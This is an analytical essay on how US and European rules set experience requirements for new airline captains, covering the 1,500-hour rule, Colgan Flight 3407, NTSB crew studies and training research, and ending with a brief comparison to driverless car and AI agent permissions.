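In its 1999 circular, the FAA expected different amounts of practice with different equipment. A crew that used an autoland system and had trained only in a simulator needed at least one automatic landing on an airline flight, in weather no worse than Category II, before beginning Category III operations. The FAA waived this requirement if the pilot had qualified in a suitable high-grade simulator. With a manual system such as a head-up display, the captain had to complete at least ten landings on airline flights.

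The difference makes sense because a pilot using a head-up display still flies the aircraft and has to follow the display's steering guidance smoothly through the last few feet. The circular also called for pilots to practice with manual guidance at least every 90 days, but with autoland only once a year, unless they had used the system on airline flights in the meantime.

An autoland system can therefore replace much of the handling experience that the Federal Aviation Agency thought captains needed in 1961, but it cannot make the captain's decisions. In a "fail passive" system, a fault should not push the aircraft significantly off its path but may leave it unable to land automatically. If such a system fails before touchdown, the 2017 template requires a go-around. A "fail operational" system can continue after certain faults, but the crew must still go around if it fails above a set height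 called the alert height.

A captain may have only a few seconds to recognize a fault, remember which kind of system is on the aircraft, and act. Training covers this situation, including go-arounds so low that the wheels may touch the runway. But the captain also has to work with the first officer, decide whether there is enough fuel for another attempt, and notice automation errors that trigger no fault warning, like the one on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951.

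Equipment credit is easier to justify for a veteran captain who is new to the type than for a first-time captain. Autoland makes familiarity with the aircraft's handling less important, and that familiarity is mainly what the veteran lacks. It does little to make up for a first-time captain's lack of practice in command. The FAA made the same distinction when it let only veterans replace hours with landings.

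Credit of this kind could also let a new captain land in dense fog at an airport with Category III equipment but not in three quarters of a mile of visibility at a smaller airport nearby. That would be reasonable if the automatic landing in fog were safer, but the captain's permission would then depend more on the runway and aircraft than on the captain.

### Rules outside Part 121

For American charter flights, which come under Part 135, the eCFR's *IFR* adds the same 100 feet and half a mile to the minimums for captains with fewer than 100 hours in command of the type. The raised minimums can't exceed the airport's alternate minimums.

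It is looser in several other ways:

- It applies only to turbine-powered airplanes, so the captain of a piston aircraft has no increase.
- It does not require the 100 hours to come from charter flights. A captain who has flown a business jet privately for 100 hours can use normal minimums on the first charter trip.
- It has no separate floor of 300 feet and one mile.

The charter rule is stricter in one respect, because captains cannot replace any of the hours with landings. A veteran who changes to a new jet at a charter company must fly all 100 hours, even if the trips are very short.

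For an ordinary approach with minimums of 200 feet and half a mile, both rules give 300 feet and one mile. Which hours count is probably the more important difference. The charter rule mainly tests whether the captain knows the aircraft, while the airline rule also requires experience commanding it in airline service, with a dispatcher, a schedule and passengers.

European guidance has generally let captains new to a type begin Category II and III operations, which involve very low visibility, after 50 hours or 20 sectors, including supervised flights. Many then add 100 meters to the required runway visual range until they reach 100 hours or 40 sectors. The American rule bars new captains from these operations until they meet the full experience requirement, unless the airline has an exemption. The more gradual European method gives new captains some practice in fog with extra visibility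 as a margin, but it relies more on their training and equipment from the start.

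## What it takes to become a captain

Higher weather minimums restrict a pilot who is already a captain. To become one, a first officer needs an unrestricted airline transport pilot certificate, a type rating, 1,000 hours of qualifying experience and a training course. At most American airlines, the pilot also needs enough seniority to win the job. Gaining that seniority can take longer than everything else, and the FAA does not regulate it.

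### What changes with command

A new captain may fly the same aircraft on the same route as the week before, but now has to make the final decisions. A first officer who suspects ice on the wings can object and decline to take part, but cannot cancel the flight. The captain can stop it by refusing to sign the release, and must do so if the flight seems unsafe. The captain also has to judge whether the aircraft is fit to fly, and must end the flight if a fault develops that makes it unfit.

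Refusing a flight is hard because passengers miss their connections, and usually nobody can prove that the flight would have gone badly. Captains can also depart from the rules in an emergency, but this is difficult because they may have only seconds to judge whether the danger is worse than what the rule protects against.

An examiner cannot easily stage a late aircraft, a tired crew and a manager who wants the flight to leave, so experience has to replace a test for this part of the job.

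### The certificate and the 1,500 hours

To earn an ordinary airline transport pilot certificate, a pilot must be at least 23 and have at least 1,500 flight hours. *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety* (Perkinson, 2026), an Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) article, lists what those hours must include: 500 of cross-country flying, 250 as pilot in command, 100 at night and 75 on instruments. Many pilots build up these hours by teaching students in small propeller aircraft.

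Some pilots can join an airline sooner, from the age of 21, with a restricted certificate. Military pilots need 750 flight hours, graduates of approved bachelor's programs in aviation need 1,000, and graduates of approved associate programs need 1,250. According to GAO's *Aviation Workforce* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, bachelor's graduates with at least 30 but fewer than 60 credit hours of aviation courses also need 1,250. The restricted certificate is enough for a first officer but not for a captain.

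Captains had long needed 1,500 flight hours when Congress raised the requirement for first officers, whom regional airlines had often hired with as few as 250. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) implemented the change, so arguments about "the 1,500-hour rule" are mostly about whom airlines may hire as first officers.

### 1,000 hours of airline experience

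The same 2013 rule also requires new captains to have 1,000 hours in certain kinds of flying, mainly as a Part 121 first officer, under section 121.436 of the eCFR. Time as captain on some charter and commuter flights and in some shared-ownership aircraft programs also counts. Under the eCFR's *Pilot in command qualifications*, the eligible charter and commuter captains include those who carry passengers in jets or in airplanes with ten or more passenger seats. In 2014, the FAA's lawyers told a cargo airline that pilots may combine time from different categories.

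Teaching in small aircraft does not count, and neither does time as first officer on a charter jet. The list also omits foreign airlines, so on a literal reading a captain with 10,000 hours at one of them would get no credit for those hours. Pilots who were already Part 121 captains on July 31, 2013, are exempt.

Military pilots can credit up to 500 hours spent in command of a multiengine turbine aircraft that needed more than one pilot, so those who flew only single-seat fighters get no credit.

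The table shows the lowest total at which different pilots could become captains, if they do all their later flying as airline first officers.

| Route | Hours when hired | First officer hours needed | Total on becoming captain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary certificate | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Associate degree | 1,250 | 1,000 | 2,250 |
| Bachelor's degree | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Military, no credit toward the 1,000 | 750 | 1,000 | 1,750 |
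| Military, 500 hours credited | 750 | 750 | 1,500 |

The last pilot meets the 1,000-hour requirement after 1,250 total hours but must fly another 250 to hold an unrestricted certificate. Few military pilots would have commanded such aircraft for 500 of their first 750 hours, so this path is legally possible but unlikely.

None of the 1,000 hours has to be on the aircraft type the captain will command. The FAA requires them so that new captains have experience of airline work. Other requirements cover familiarity with the aircraft: the type rating, the new captain's supervised flights and the 100-hour weather restriction.

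### Training for the captain's seat

First officers take an upgrade course to become captain on an aircraft type they already fly. Pilots who have not served as first officer on that type need a fuller course.

In 2020, the FAA redesigned the upgrade course so that trainees no longer had to repeat the full list of ground subjects and flight maneuvers. It reasoned that first officers now held the same grade of certificate as captains and had already mastered the aircraft, so each airline could concentrate on what was new. The course must still cover rare, high-risk situations, controls that a pilot can reach only from the captain's seat, and tasks that only captains perform. ALPA opposed the reduction because some pilots had learned the material many years earlier. The FAA answered that those pilots reviewed it in their regular training.

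The 2020 rule also added leadership and command training, which covers managing a crew, its workload and its decisions. Trainees discuss good and bad examples with an instructor and then practice in simulator scenarios. The NTSB wanted the discussions held in person, but the FAA allowed video as long as an instructor led them. Captains also learn how to mentor new pilots in professional standards. The FAA dropped a proposal to make every airline set up a committee to run a formal mentoring program.

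Captains already in the job had until April 2023 to take the ground training, and all captains must repeat it every 36 months. The FAA shortened other recurrent ground training at the same time. It expected the whole rule to cost airlines $90.0 million over ten years and save them $95.5 million.

ALPA did not want pilots to fail on leadership alone unless their airline had clear, measurable standards for it. The FAA replied that it had not proposed to evaluate leadership in the proficiency check. A trainee can therefore complete the leadership course and pass the check without being graded on command. This leaves much of the judgment about command to the check pilot on the supervised flights.

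A little evidence on leadership training comes from one airline. In July 2004, when Pinnacle Airlines' upgrade course included two hours on leadership, 22 percent of trainee captains failed on their first attempt. That October, a Pinnacle crew on a flight without passengers stalled their aircraft, lost both engines and died in the crash. The airline expanded the leadership training to eight hours, and by October 2006, 92 percent of trainees were passing on their first attempt. The higher pass rate on the airline's own course does not establish that trainees became better captains.

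#### Special airports

Captains also need a special-airport qualification to fly to or from certain airports. The eCFR's *Pilot in command airport qualification* allows the FAA to require it because of mountains or complicated approach or departure procedures. Either pilot can satisfy the requirement by having recently landed and taken off there, and the FAA (1989) explained in a circular that this pilot must have been serving as a crew member at the time.

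A new captain may therefore fly to a mountain airport for the first time if the first officer was there last spring, apparently even when the first officer only monitored that flight. The requirement ensures that someone in the cockpit knows what the airport looks like, but it is weak evidence that either pilot has practiced landing there.

### Seniority and the shortage of captains

U.S. airlines generally rank pilots by hire date. When a captain's position opens, the most senior eligible pilot who bids for it gets the training place. A first officer who flies 75 hours a month reaches 1,000 hours in a little over 13 months, but may wait many more years to become a captain if senior colleagues want the same job.

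Other first officers are senior enough for promotion but refuse it to keep their choice of trips. A captain can therefore have much less experience than the first officer. Pilots who change airlines usually start again at the bottom, even after years in command. Aero Crew News' *We've Got Spirit* (2026), a recruiting article by the regional airline Envoy Air, lists "seniority progression" among the things experienced pilots consider when choosing an employer.

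Promoting pilots by seniority does not select the best leaders, but it protects captains who refuse flights, because a manager cannot give the next promotion to somebody more agreeable. It also means that many new captains have much more experience than the law requires, at least while enough senior pilots want the job.

That changed at the regional airlines after the pandemic. The larger airlines encouraged many pilots to retire early in 2020, then hired more than 15,000 replacements in 2021 and 2022. According to the GAO, the larger airlines took captains from the regional airlines, including newly promoted ones, and some first officers. The regional airlines could hire more first officers from flight schools, but could not promote them until they had enough experience.

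The shortage of captains then slowed the training of new ones, because airlines flew less and first officers gained hours more slowly. A first officer who flies 40 hours a month instead of 75 needs 25 months to reach 1,000 hours. One large airline told the GAO it withdrew regional service from 29 airports in 2022. CAPA's *Regional Airline Association CEO* (2026) quotes the association's head as saying the industry had parked "almost a thousand jets" at the worst point.

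Airlines responded by paying pilots more. Average first-year pay for regional first officers rose from about $52 an hour in 2021 to $93 in 2024, and one airline offered retention bonuses of up to $150,000. By 2025, airlines told the GAO that pilot supply no longer limited their schedules. The GAO, which interviewed a selected group of airlines, airports and others, also attributed the loss of small-town service to higher costs, larger aircraft and travelers who preferred to drive.

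The experience requirement worked as intended during the shortage, as airlines cut flights when they could not find eligible captains. But a shortage also removes the extra experience that seniority usually provides. If an airline promotes all its pilots as soon as they reach 1,000 hours, it relies entirely on 1,000 hours being enough.

### Europe's command course

European captains also need 1,500 hours for their licence, including 500 in aircraft operated by more than one pilot. First officers there can start at an airline with a commercial licence and roughly 200 hours, so they can gain most of the 1,500 in an airline cockpit. An American who takes the ordinary route needs at least 2,500 hours to become a captain, but only 1,000 have to come from airline or similar flying. A European can therefore become a captain with fewer total hours but more airline hours, although many airlines ask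 for much more than the minimum.

The European command course includes simulator training, a proficiency check in the captain's role and instruction in a captain's responsibilities. The trainee then makes at least 10 supervised flights, if already qualified on the aircraft type, and takes a line check. When flights last two hours, the American minimum of 25 hours for jets requires more flights than the European one. When they last ten hours, an American trainee can finish after four flights, while a European still needs 10 and so gets more practice in the decisions that come with each departure and arrival.

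### Colgan Air Flight 3407

On the night of February 12, 2009, a Colgan Air Bombardier Q400 turboprop crashed into a house while approaching Buffalo, New York. All 49 people on board and one person on the ground died.

According to the NTSB, the captain had 3,379 flight hours, including 111 on the Q400, and the first officer had 2,244. The captain had already served as a captain on a smaller turboprop. The FAA's 75-hour pairing limit allowed them to fly together because his Q400 hours were enough on their own.

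The crew had set the stall warning to come on early because of ice, but had chosen an approach speed for flying without ice. Neither pilot noticed how slow the aircraft had become. The stick shaker warned them while they were still above the stall speed. The captain should have lowered the nose and added full power. Instead, he pulled back, which caused the stall, and kept pulling against an automatic system that pushed the nose down. The first officer raised the flaps without being asked, which made recovery harder. The aircraft hit the ground less than half a minute after the first warning.

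The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's inappropriate response to the stall warning. It listed four contributing factors, none of which was a lack of flight hours: the pilots' failure to monitor their speed, their failure to follow the rule against nonessential activity during critical phases of flight, the captain's failure to manage the flight effectively, and Colgan's inadequate procedures for choosing speeds in ice.

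The investigators also found that the captain had failed several flight tests during his career and had not told Colgan about all of them when he applied. They found that stall training at the time had not fully prepared the crew for an unexpected stall. The one-day leadership course in Colgan's upgrade program focused on a captain's administrative duties and taught little about exercising authority over a crew.

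#### How Congress came to require more hours

ALPA had lobbied for stricter pilot standards before the accident, and victims' families campaigned for them afterward. Perkinson also cites three earlier regional airline accidents, two in 2004 and one in 2006, in which the NTSB found that crews had deviated from standard procedures. Congress passed the Airline Safety and FAA Extension Act, which became law on August 1, 2010.

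The Act required every Part 121 pilot to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which extended the 1,500-hour requirement to first officers. It also led to better pilot records, more training in recovering from extreme aircraft attitudes, tighter limits on duty time, and the leadership and mentoring training that the FAA added in 2020. Several of these measures matched the NTSB's findings more closely than the 1,500-hour requirement did.

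#### The objection that both pilots had enough hours

The captain had more than twice the 1,500 hours that Congress later required, and the first officer had almost 750 hours more than the minimum. The rule would have allowed both of them to fly that night.

Defenders of the rule can answer that it applies at hiring. According to the NTSB, the captain had only 618 hours when he joined Colgan, and the first officer had just under 1,500. Under the present rule, neither could have started when they did without qualifying for a restricted certificate. The captain's weak instrument skills dated from early in his career, so more experience before he joined an airline might have exposed or corrected them. An instructor in small aircraft also sees students stall and recover many times.

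This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on early hours teaching something that later ones do not. The captain flew about 2,760 hours after Colgan hired him. Even if all of his 1,030 hours in command were at Colgan, he flew over 1,700 there as a first officer, so he would also have met today's 1,000-hour requirement for captains. The rule would have delayed the first officer by only a few weeks.

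The union relies more on the record since the Act. Perkinson counts nearly 1,100 deaths in US airline accidents in the 20 years before it and reports that the fatality rate fell 99.8 percent between 2010 and 2024. But the FAA did not adopt the first officer requirement until 2013, and the Act also changed training, rest and record-keeping. The death count also includes airline accidents of all causes. The comparison ends just before January 2025, when a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The record is consistent with the rule having saved lives, but it cannot show how many, or whether 1,000 hours would have worked as well.

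Both sides have money at stake. *Trump's FAA Nominee Challenged The 1,500 Hour Rule for Pilots*, an opinion post on the blog View from the Wing, accuses the union of using the rule to make pilots scarce and keep wages high. The regional airlines that want other ways for pilots to qualify would benefit from a larger supply of pilots.

### Where the 1,500-hour rule stands

The requirement remains in force in late 2026, after several attempts to change or avoid it. In 2022, Republic Airways asked the FAA to let graduates of its academy qualify with 750 hours, the minimum for military pilots, but the FAA refused. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the Regional Airline Association had supported the petition, arguing that the structured training would be safer and more relevant.

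The next year, Senator John Thune proposed an amendment that would have given more weight to the quality of training. Flying's *Senate Amendment Could Alter 1500 Hour Pilot Rule* reported that ALPA and several Democratic senators opposed it, saying it would weaken safety standards. SkyWest instead used a subsidiary that flies 30-seat jets under Part 135 commuter rules, which do not require first officers to hold the airline certificate. Perkinson reports that the US Department of Transportation approved the service in 2025.

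That year, President Trump nominated Republic's chief executive, Bryan Bedford, to run the FAA. Bloomberg Government's *FAA Nominee Leaves Door Open to Pilot Rule Training Changes* (2025) reported that he declined to commit to the rule at his confirmation hearing in June. The Families of Flight 3407 said the transportation secretary had assured them there were no plans to change it. In December, Bedford told senators he fully supported the 1,500 hours together with structured training.

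Congress had already ordered a new kind of structured training, the Enhanced Qualification Program, in 2024. An FAA advisory committee had designed it in *Recommendation 16-8* as another path to the restricted certificate. The FAA missed the November 2024 deadline and published its guidance on July 31, 2026.

The FAA's *Enhanced Qualification Program* (2026) describes a voluntary course in five phases, from an initial assessment to training in one airline's procedures. Completing it does not reduce the flight hours a pilot needs. Graduates must still take the airline's full initial course, even where it repeats the same tasks, so they and their employers may see little reason to pay for both.

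The guidance describes a possible way to reduce the hours. Airlines that train under a separate FAA program, the Advanced Qualification Program, can request alternatives to the normal experience requirements and use parts of the new course to support their case, but the course alone is not enough for approval. An airline that wants to hire pilots with fewer hours would have to persuade the FAA that its training can replace what those pilots would have learned in the missing flight hours.

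## What flight hours measure, and what they miss

American rules count several kinds of flight experience separately, and a pilot can have a lot of one kind and almost none of another. An airline that wants the FAA to accept fewer hours therefore has to specify which hours it means.

### Five units of experience

| Unit | Where the rules use it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Total flight hours | 1,500 for an ordinary airline transport pilot certificate | How much of the flying resembled airline work |
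| Hours on the type, in either seat | 75 for the pairing limit | Whether the pilot was in command |
| Hours on the type in one role | 100 as first officer for the landing limits, 100 in command for normal weather minimums | How many landings the pilot made, and in what weather |
| Takeoffs and landings | Three in 90 days to stay current | Everything between takeoff and landing |
| Days | 120 to complete the 100 hours of consolidation | What the pilot did on those days |

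Three hypothetical pilots of the same aircraft type show how far these units can diverge.

| | New captain, promoted on the type | Veteran captain, new to the type | Long-haul first officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total hours | 7,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| Hours on the type | 3,040 | 60 | 700 |
| Hours in command of the type | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Takeoffs and landings in the last 90 days | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Has the 75 hours for pairing | Yes | No | Yes |
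| Can use normal weather minimums as captain | No | No | Not a captain |
| Has made enough recent landings | Yes | Yes | No |

The new captain's years as a first officer satisfy the pairing limit but not the weather limit, which counts only time in command. The veteran has by far the most total hours but meets neither limit. The long-haul first officer knows the aircraft well but shares a small number of landings with other pilots and must requalify before the next trip.

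Some evidence suggests that the type of flight hours counted matters. *Pilot experience and performance in an airline environment* (Todd and Thomas, 2013), a review of earlier research for Australia's transport safety investigator, describes a study by Wiggins and Bollwerk (2006) in which pilots with more time in command, rather than more total time, tended to make better decisions in flight. Hours flown in the previous 90 days also predicted better decisions. The study supports counting command time separately, but because it covered general aviation, which is mostly private and other non-airline flying, it can't show how much command time an airline captain needs.

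### Crews that had accidents

The NTSB published *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* in January 1994, fifteen months before the FAA issued the pairing rule. The review examined 36 accidents and one incident between 1978 and 1990. Investigators had found that the crew's actions caused or contributed to all 37.

Few of these pilots were beginners by total hours. Half the captains had at least 14,000 hours, and half the first officers had more than 5,110. Among the 34 first officers whose total hours the NTSB could establish, the least experienced had 1,800, more than Congress later required.

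The first officers looked much newer by narrower measures. Of the 32 whose length of service the NTSB knew, 17 were in their first year as a first officer at that airline. Five of 29 had fewer than 100 hours as a first officer on that type of aircraft.

These numbers mean little without a base rate. If half of all first officers at the time were in their first year, 17 out of 32 would be about what chance would produce. The NTSB had no such figure for years of service, but it collected hours in role and type for 1,649 first officers flying at four airlines on a random day in 1993. The accident group had much less experience than the first officers at one major airline and about the same as those at another. The NTSB could not draw a conclusion from this comparison, which also used data from a later period than the accidents.

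#### Pilots who had just met

The study's results on crew familiarity are harder to dismiss. Of the 15 crews with usable records, 11 were on their first day flying together. Seven of 16 crews were on their first flight together.

To estimate how often crews on ordinary flights were new to each other, the NTSB asked airlines how long their crews stayed together. If an average pairing lasts ten days, one day in ten is a first day. First days made up an estimated 6.8 percent of days at one airline and 30.3 percent at another, compared with 73 percent in the accident group. First flights together made up an estimated 2.8 to 10.5 percent of flights at four airlines, compared with 44 percent in the accident group.

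The missing records are a serious weakness, but they probably don't explain the whole difference. Even if none of the 21 crews with missing records was on its first flight together, the accident group's share would be 19 percent, almost twice the highest airline estimate. The result for first days is less secure, because the same assumption would lower the share to 30 percent, about the same as the higher of the two estimates.

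Similarly, in a 1986 NASA simulator experiment, crews who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors than crews who had not.

None of the American experience requirements counts the time two pilots have flown together. Two pilots with 5,000 hours each on a 737 satisfy the pairing rule even if they met just before the flight. The Denver pilots had never flown together either, but the rule that followed their accident covered only how long each pilot had flown the aircraft type.

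#### The new pilot as monitor

Captains and first officers usually take turns flying, so the captain should be flying in about half of accidents. In the NTSB's sample, the captain was flying in 30 of 37. Captains often take the controls in bad weather or an emergency, so the NTSB set aside 22 accidents in which such circumstances might have affected who flew. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If each pilot were equally likely to be flying, the captain would be flying in at least 13 of 15 accidents in only about one in 270 samples.

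The study's count of errors suggests a reason. In 31 of the 37 accidents, one crew member failed to notice or challenge another's mistake. The mistake that most often went unchallenged was a captain's failure to do something the situation required. A first officer may hesitate to correct a captain, while a captain can order a first officer to fix the same mistake.

This exposes a limit of the rule that gives difficult landings to the captain. The rule keeps a new first officer off the controls but makes them the monitor, which also takes experience. The NTSB's figures show that moving an inexperienced pilot to monitoring does not remove the risk of inexperience. They don't show that the rule is a mistake, because the 15 accidents exclude those in which weather played a part.

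#### Recent flying

In the 90 days before their accidents, these captains had flown a median of 174 hours and the first officers 146, in line with what the NTSB expected at airlines. But the NTSB had recent flight hours for only 23 captains and 17 first officers, and a median doesn't show the occasional pilot who has been off duty for weeks, as the first officers at Denver and LaGuardia had been.

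### Crash risk and total hours

Li and colleagues (2003) studied crash risk in a cohort of professional pilots. A study of accidents alone cannot be used to calculate risk, because it leaves out the pilots who flew safely. According to Todd and Thomas's summary of the results, pilots with fewer than 5,000 total hours were almost twice as likely to have an accident as more experienced ones. The benefit of experience leveled off at about 10,000 hours.

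This is good evidence that experience and safety go together over a career, but it is hard to apply to the airline gates. The pilots flew commuter aircraft and air taxis, whose fatal crash rates per hour were 10 to 45 times those of major airlines. A group that extends to 5,000 hours also combines newly qualified pilots with others who have worked for years. And the study sorted pilots by total hours, so the Denver captain would have been in a safer group despite having only 33 hours in command of the DC-9.

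McFadden (1996), another study in the same review, found that airline pilots had fewer pilot-error accidents as their total hours increased. Pilots at major airlines also had fewer of these accidents than pilots at other airlines. Since major airlines tend to employ pilots with more hours, some of the apparent benefit of experience may come from the employer's training, aircraft and routes.

Researchers also have to account for how much pilots fly. Hunter (2001) found that recent flying hours and landings were related to involvement in accidents, but warned that this might reflect exposure. A pilot who makes 300 landings a year has more chances to crash than one who makes 30, even if each landing is safer.

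Experienced pilots may also take on more difficult flying. Salvatore and colleagues (1986) found that airline transport pilots had fewer fatal accidents in general aviation than private pilots with comparable flying time, but nearly half of the airline transport pilots' fatal accidents occurred during aerobatics. Airline rules also assign the most difficult landings to captains, so a simple comparison with new first officers' landings would make captains look worse than they are.

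### How pilots perform on checks and ordinary flights

Airline accidents are rare, so some researchers measure how well pilots fly instead. Todd and Thomas first did this in 2012, when they studied crews on 287 ordinary airline flights. They split each rank into two groups by total flight hours, dividing first officers at 1,500 hours and captains at 5,000. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the study found no significant differences in technical performance between the groups, and only minor differences in areas like teamwork, depending on who was flying with whom.

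First officers with fewer hours kept the autopilot on until a lower altitude. This may be sensible caution, but it means they flew less of each approach by hand. Two pilots can therefore log the same number of hours and get different amounts of practice.

Ordinary flights rarely test the skills that experience is supposed to build. Two crews may perform equally well on a clear afternoon but very differently when an engine fails, and 287 flights are unlikely to include many failures. Failing to find a statistically significant difference between two groups also does not show that they are equally good.

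Todd and Thomas's 2013 study partly addressed this by adding simulator checks with engine failures and other emergencies. It used records from three airlines and again divided pilots at 1,500 hours. All the pilots eventually passed, including a few at one airline who had failed items on a line check. But in several areas, a larger share of the high-hour pilots exceeded the required standard.

| Airline and check | Skill | Low-hour pilots exceeding the standard | High-hour pilots exceeding the standard |
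|---|---|---|---|
| A, simulator | Instrument landing system approach | 68% | 90% |
| A, simulator | Awareness of the situation | 74% | 88% |
| B, simulator | Aircraft handling | 16% | 69% |
| B, simulator | Command | 11% | 66% |
| C, ordinary flight | Landing | 31% | 58% |
| C, ordinary flight | Leadership and management | 25% | 52% |

The biggest differences were at Airline B, where the simulator group had only 19 low-hour pilots. Most other measures showed no significant difference, and the pattern varied between airlines. At Airline A, the pilots were relief pilots who flew only during the cruise, so they had little opportunity to practice approaches at work.

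Todd and Thomas went further than their data support when they concluded that there was no evidence that the low-hour pilots were less competent. Both groups had a pass rate of 100 percent, but everyone who stays in the job has to pass, so that rate cannot show a difference between them. Ratings above the pass mark can show one, and the experienced pilots' ratings were generally higher.

The study acknowledges that check captains may mark pilots according to rank, giving a new first officer a 3 out of 5 for a performance that would earn a veteran a 4. The captains did not know what the researchers were testing, but they could take a pilot's experience into account. To separate skill from reputation, someone would have to score the flights without knowing who was flying.

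### Training results after the 1,500-hour rule

The 1,500-hour rule is closer to an experiment because it forced regional airlines to change whom they hired. *Pilot Source Study 2015* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2017) compared the training records of pilots who joined before and after the rule took effect in August 2013. The earlier records came from 13 regional airlines and the later ones from 19.

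| | Hired before the rule | Hired after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average total flight hours | 1,597 | 3,071 |
| Average extra training sessions or repeated tests | 0.52 | 1.20 |
| Completed training | 93.4% | 83.6% |

The later pilots had almost twice as many hours and did worse. This doesn't show that flying more made them worse pilots, because the two groups also differed in background. The share with aviation degrees fell from 66 to 51 percent, while the share with military experience rose from 3 to 12 percent. The later group also included former lawyers, mechanics and business owners, many of whom were probably changing careers. Some had learned to fly long before they started airline training.

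Within each period, the relationship between hours and training even ran in opposite directions:

| Average total hours of pilots who needed | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 1,647 | 2,896 |
| Some extra training | 1,439 | 3,103 |

The pilots who needed help had slightly fewer hours than the others before the 2013 rule and slightly more after it. This is probably because a high total came to indicate a different sort of applicant, such as an older pilot who had spent years outside the airlines, and not because flying experience had become harmful.

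Total hours barely predicted who would struggle. Together with a degree from an accredited flight program, they accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in extra training.

#### The 2018 study

*Pilot Source Study 2018* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2020) repeated the work with 9,776 pilots hired by five regional airlines between 2015 and 2018. Among pilots with 750 to 999 hours, 95.7 percent completed training, compared with 94.0 percent of those with 1,000 to 1,500 hours. Among all pilots who had either finished or left training, 89 percent completed it.

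The pilots with fewer than 1,500 hours had come from the military or approved degree programs, so they had completed selective, structured training. They were also younger and more recently out of school, and both were associated with better results. The study cannot show how someone with 900 hours and no such background would have done, because airlines could not hire that person.

The study also looked at supervised line flying, which is closer to the real job. New first officers averaged 38 supervised hours, well above the minimum of 25. Because scheduling can cause delays, the study identified pilots who needed unusually long supervision compared with others at the same airline. Total flight hours had no significant relationship with needing longer supervision, but pilots who had failed more FAA flight tests earlier in their careers tended to need more of it.

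A logbook records an hour flown badly the same way as an hour flown well, while a record of failed tests at least includes someone's judgment. The Colgan captain had more than enough hours, but he also had a history of failures. In a 1994 study, the NTSB had looked for the same pattern and found that 7 of 15 accident captains had at least one unsatisfactory rating on their record. It drew no conclusion because it had no comparable figure for other captains.

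#### How far to trust these studies

The range of flight hours associated with the best performance has differed from study to study. In the 2010 study, pilots with 501 to 1,000 hours did best. In the 2012 study, pilots in that range needed more extra training, and those with 1,001 to 1,500 hours did best. If pilots became ready for an airline at a natural threshold of hours, the results should have been more consistent.

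The sponsors also had a stake in the subject. The *2015 Pilot Source Study* summary says that industry and educators commissioned the 2012 research. The board that accredits university flight programs undertook the 2018 study, in which graduates of those programs did well. The sponsors' stake doesn't invalidate the results, but an independent repeat would be useful.

All these studies measure success in training, and Smith and colleagues explicitly made no prediction about later performance in airline flying. Defenders of the 1,500-hour rule could accept these results and still argue that the extra hours help in an emergency three years later. The pilots in the 2018 study also joined before the pandemic, so their records cannot show how the rapid hiring and captain shortages after it affected new crews.

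### Pilots who stay and pilots who leave

Experienced pilots are partly a selected group. In the 2018 study, 926 pilots left during training, before most of them could have logged many hours at the airline. Performance was the recorded reason for half of these departures and resignation for more than a quarter, although airlines sometimes let a failing pilot resign. Other pilots leave later, after failing checks.

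Suppose an airline hires 100 pilots. Ninety of them each make one serious mistake in every 100 flights, and the other ten each make six. The group averages 1.5 mistakes per 100 flights. If the ten weakest pilots leave during the first year, the average falls to 1.0. A researcher who compared new pilots with second-year pilots would see the error rate drop by a third, even though nobody had improved.

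Departures can also hide the benefit of experience. Regional airlines lose many of their pilots to larger carriers, and those who leave may be the strongest. The high-hour pilots who remain could then perform worse than the newcomers, even if every pilot improves with practice.

This distinction affects how a gate should be designed. If pilots improve with practice, making them wait until they have 100 hours gives them time to get better. If instead the weak ones leave, the wait gives the airline time to find them, and the checks during that period matter more than the flying. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to follow the same pilots over time, including those who leave.

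### No direct test of 75 or 100 hours

None of these studies compares pilots just below the 75-hour or 100-hour threshold with pilots just above it, and the FAA cited no such comparison when it adopted the thresholds in 1961 and 1995. The research supports the idea that pilots learn from relevant experience, but it does not show that 100 hours is a better threshold than 60 or 150.

Accident records are unlikely to settle the matter. From 1978 to 1990, the NTSB cited crew errors in 29 fatal accidents at Part 121 airlines, or about two a year. Only some of those crews would have included a pilot near one of the thresholds.

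Suppose 5,000 pilots a year each spend 100 hours under a restriction, or 500,000 hours a year in total. If experienced pilots had one serious accident per million hours, and new pilots had twice as many, then ten years of records should contain about ten accidents among new pilots instead of five. But counts this small vary so much by chance that a researcher who waited for at least ten accidents before calling new pilots more dangerous would miss a real doubling of the risk 46 percent of the time. If accidents were ten times rarer, collecting the same amount of evidence would take a century, and the aircraft and training would change in that time.

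The hour requirements also prevent airlines from collecting the most useful evidence. New captains in the United States don't normally land in half a mile of visibility, so few landings show how well they would do it. Airlines can pair two pilots who each have fewer than 75 hours on the type only where the FAA has granted a deviation. A restriction that has been in force for decades can look successful because nobody sees what would happen without it.

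Researchers could measure the quality of landings instead of waiting for accidents. New first officers may land in snow and strong crosswinds while a check pilot supervises, and airliners record data on every flight. An airline could compare those landings with landings in similar weather by first officers who have passed 100 hours. For captains, European airlines may offer a better comparison, since new captains there can begin low-visibility approaches sooner. Neither method would measure crash risk directly, but either could show whether pilots are still improving as they approach 100 hours.

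## How driverless cars and AI agents are given permissions today

California requires driverless car companies to gain experience, measured in miles, before they can charge passengers. It also approves their cars only for stated places, roads and conditions, much as the FAA keeps new captains out of the worst weather. AI agents generally don't need such a permit, so the people who build and use them decide how much the agents may do.

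### The operational design domain

An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its maker designed it to work. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* gives weather, time of day, traffic and road features as examples. One domain might cover the streets of San Francisco at any hour, in rain but not in snow.

The manufacturer proposes the domain, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether to approve it. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the manufacturer to certify that it designed the car to be incapable of driving itself outside that domain. The car should therefore be unable to continue past its limit, whereas a new captain in fog has to choose to go around at 300 feet.

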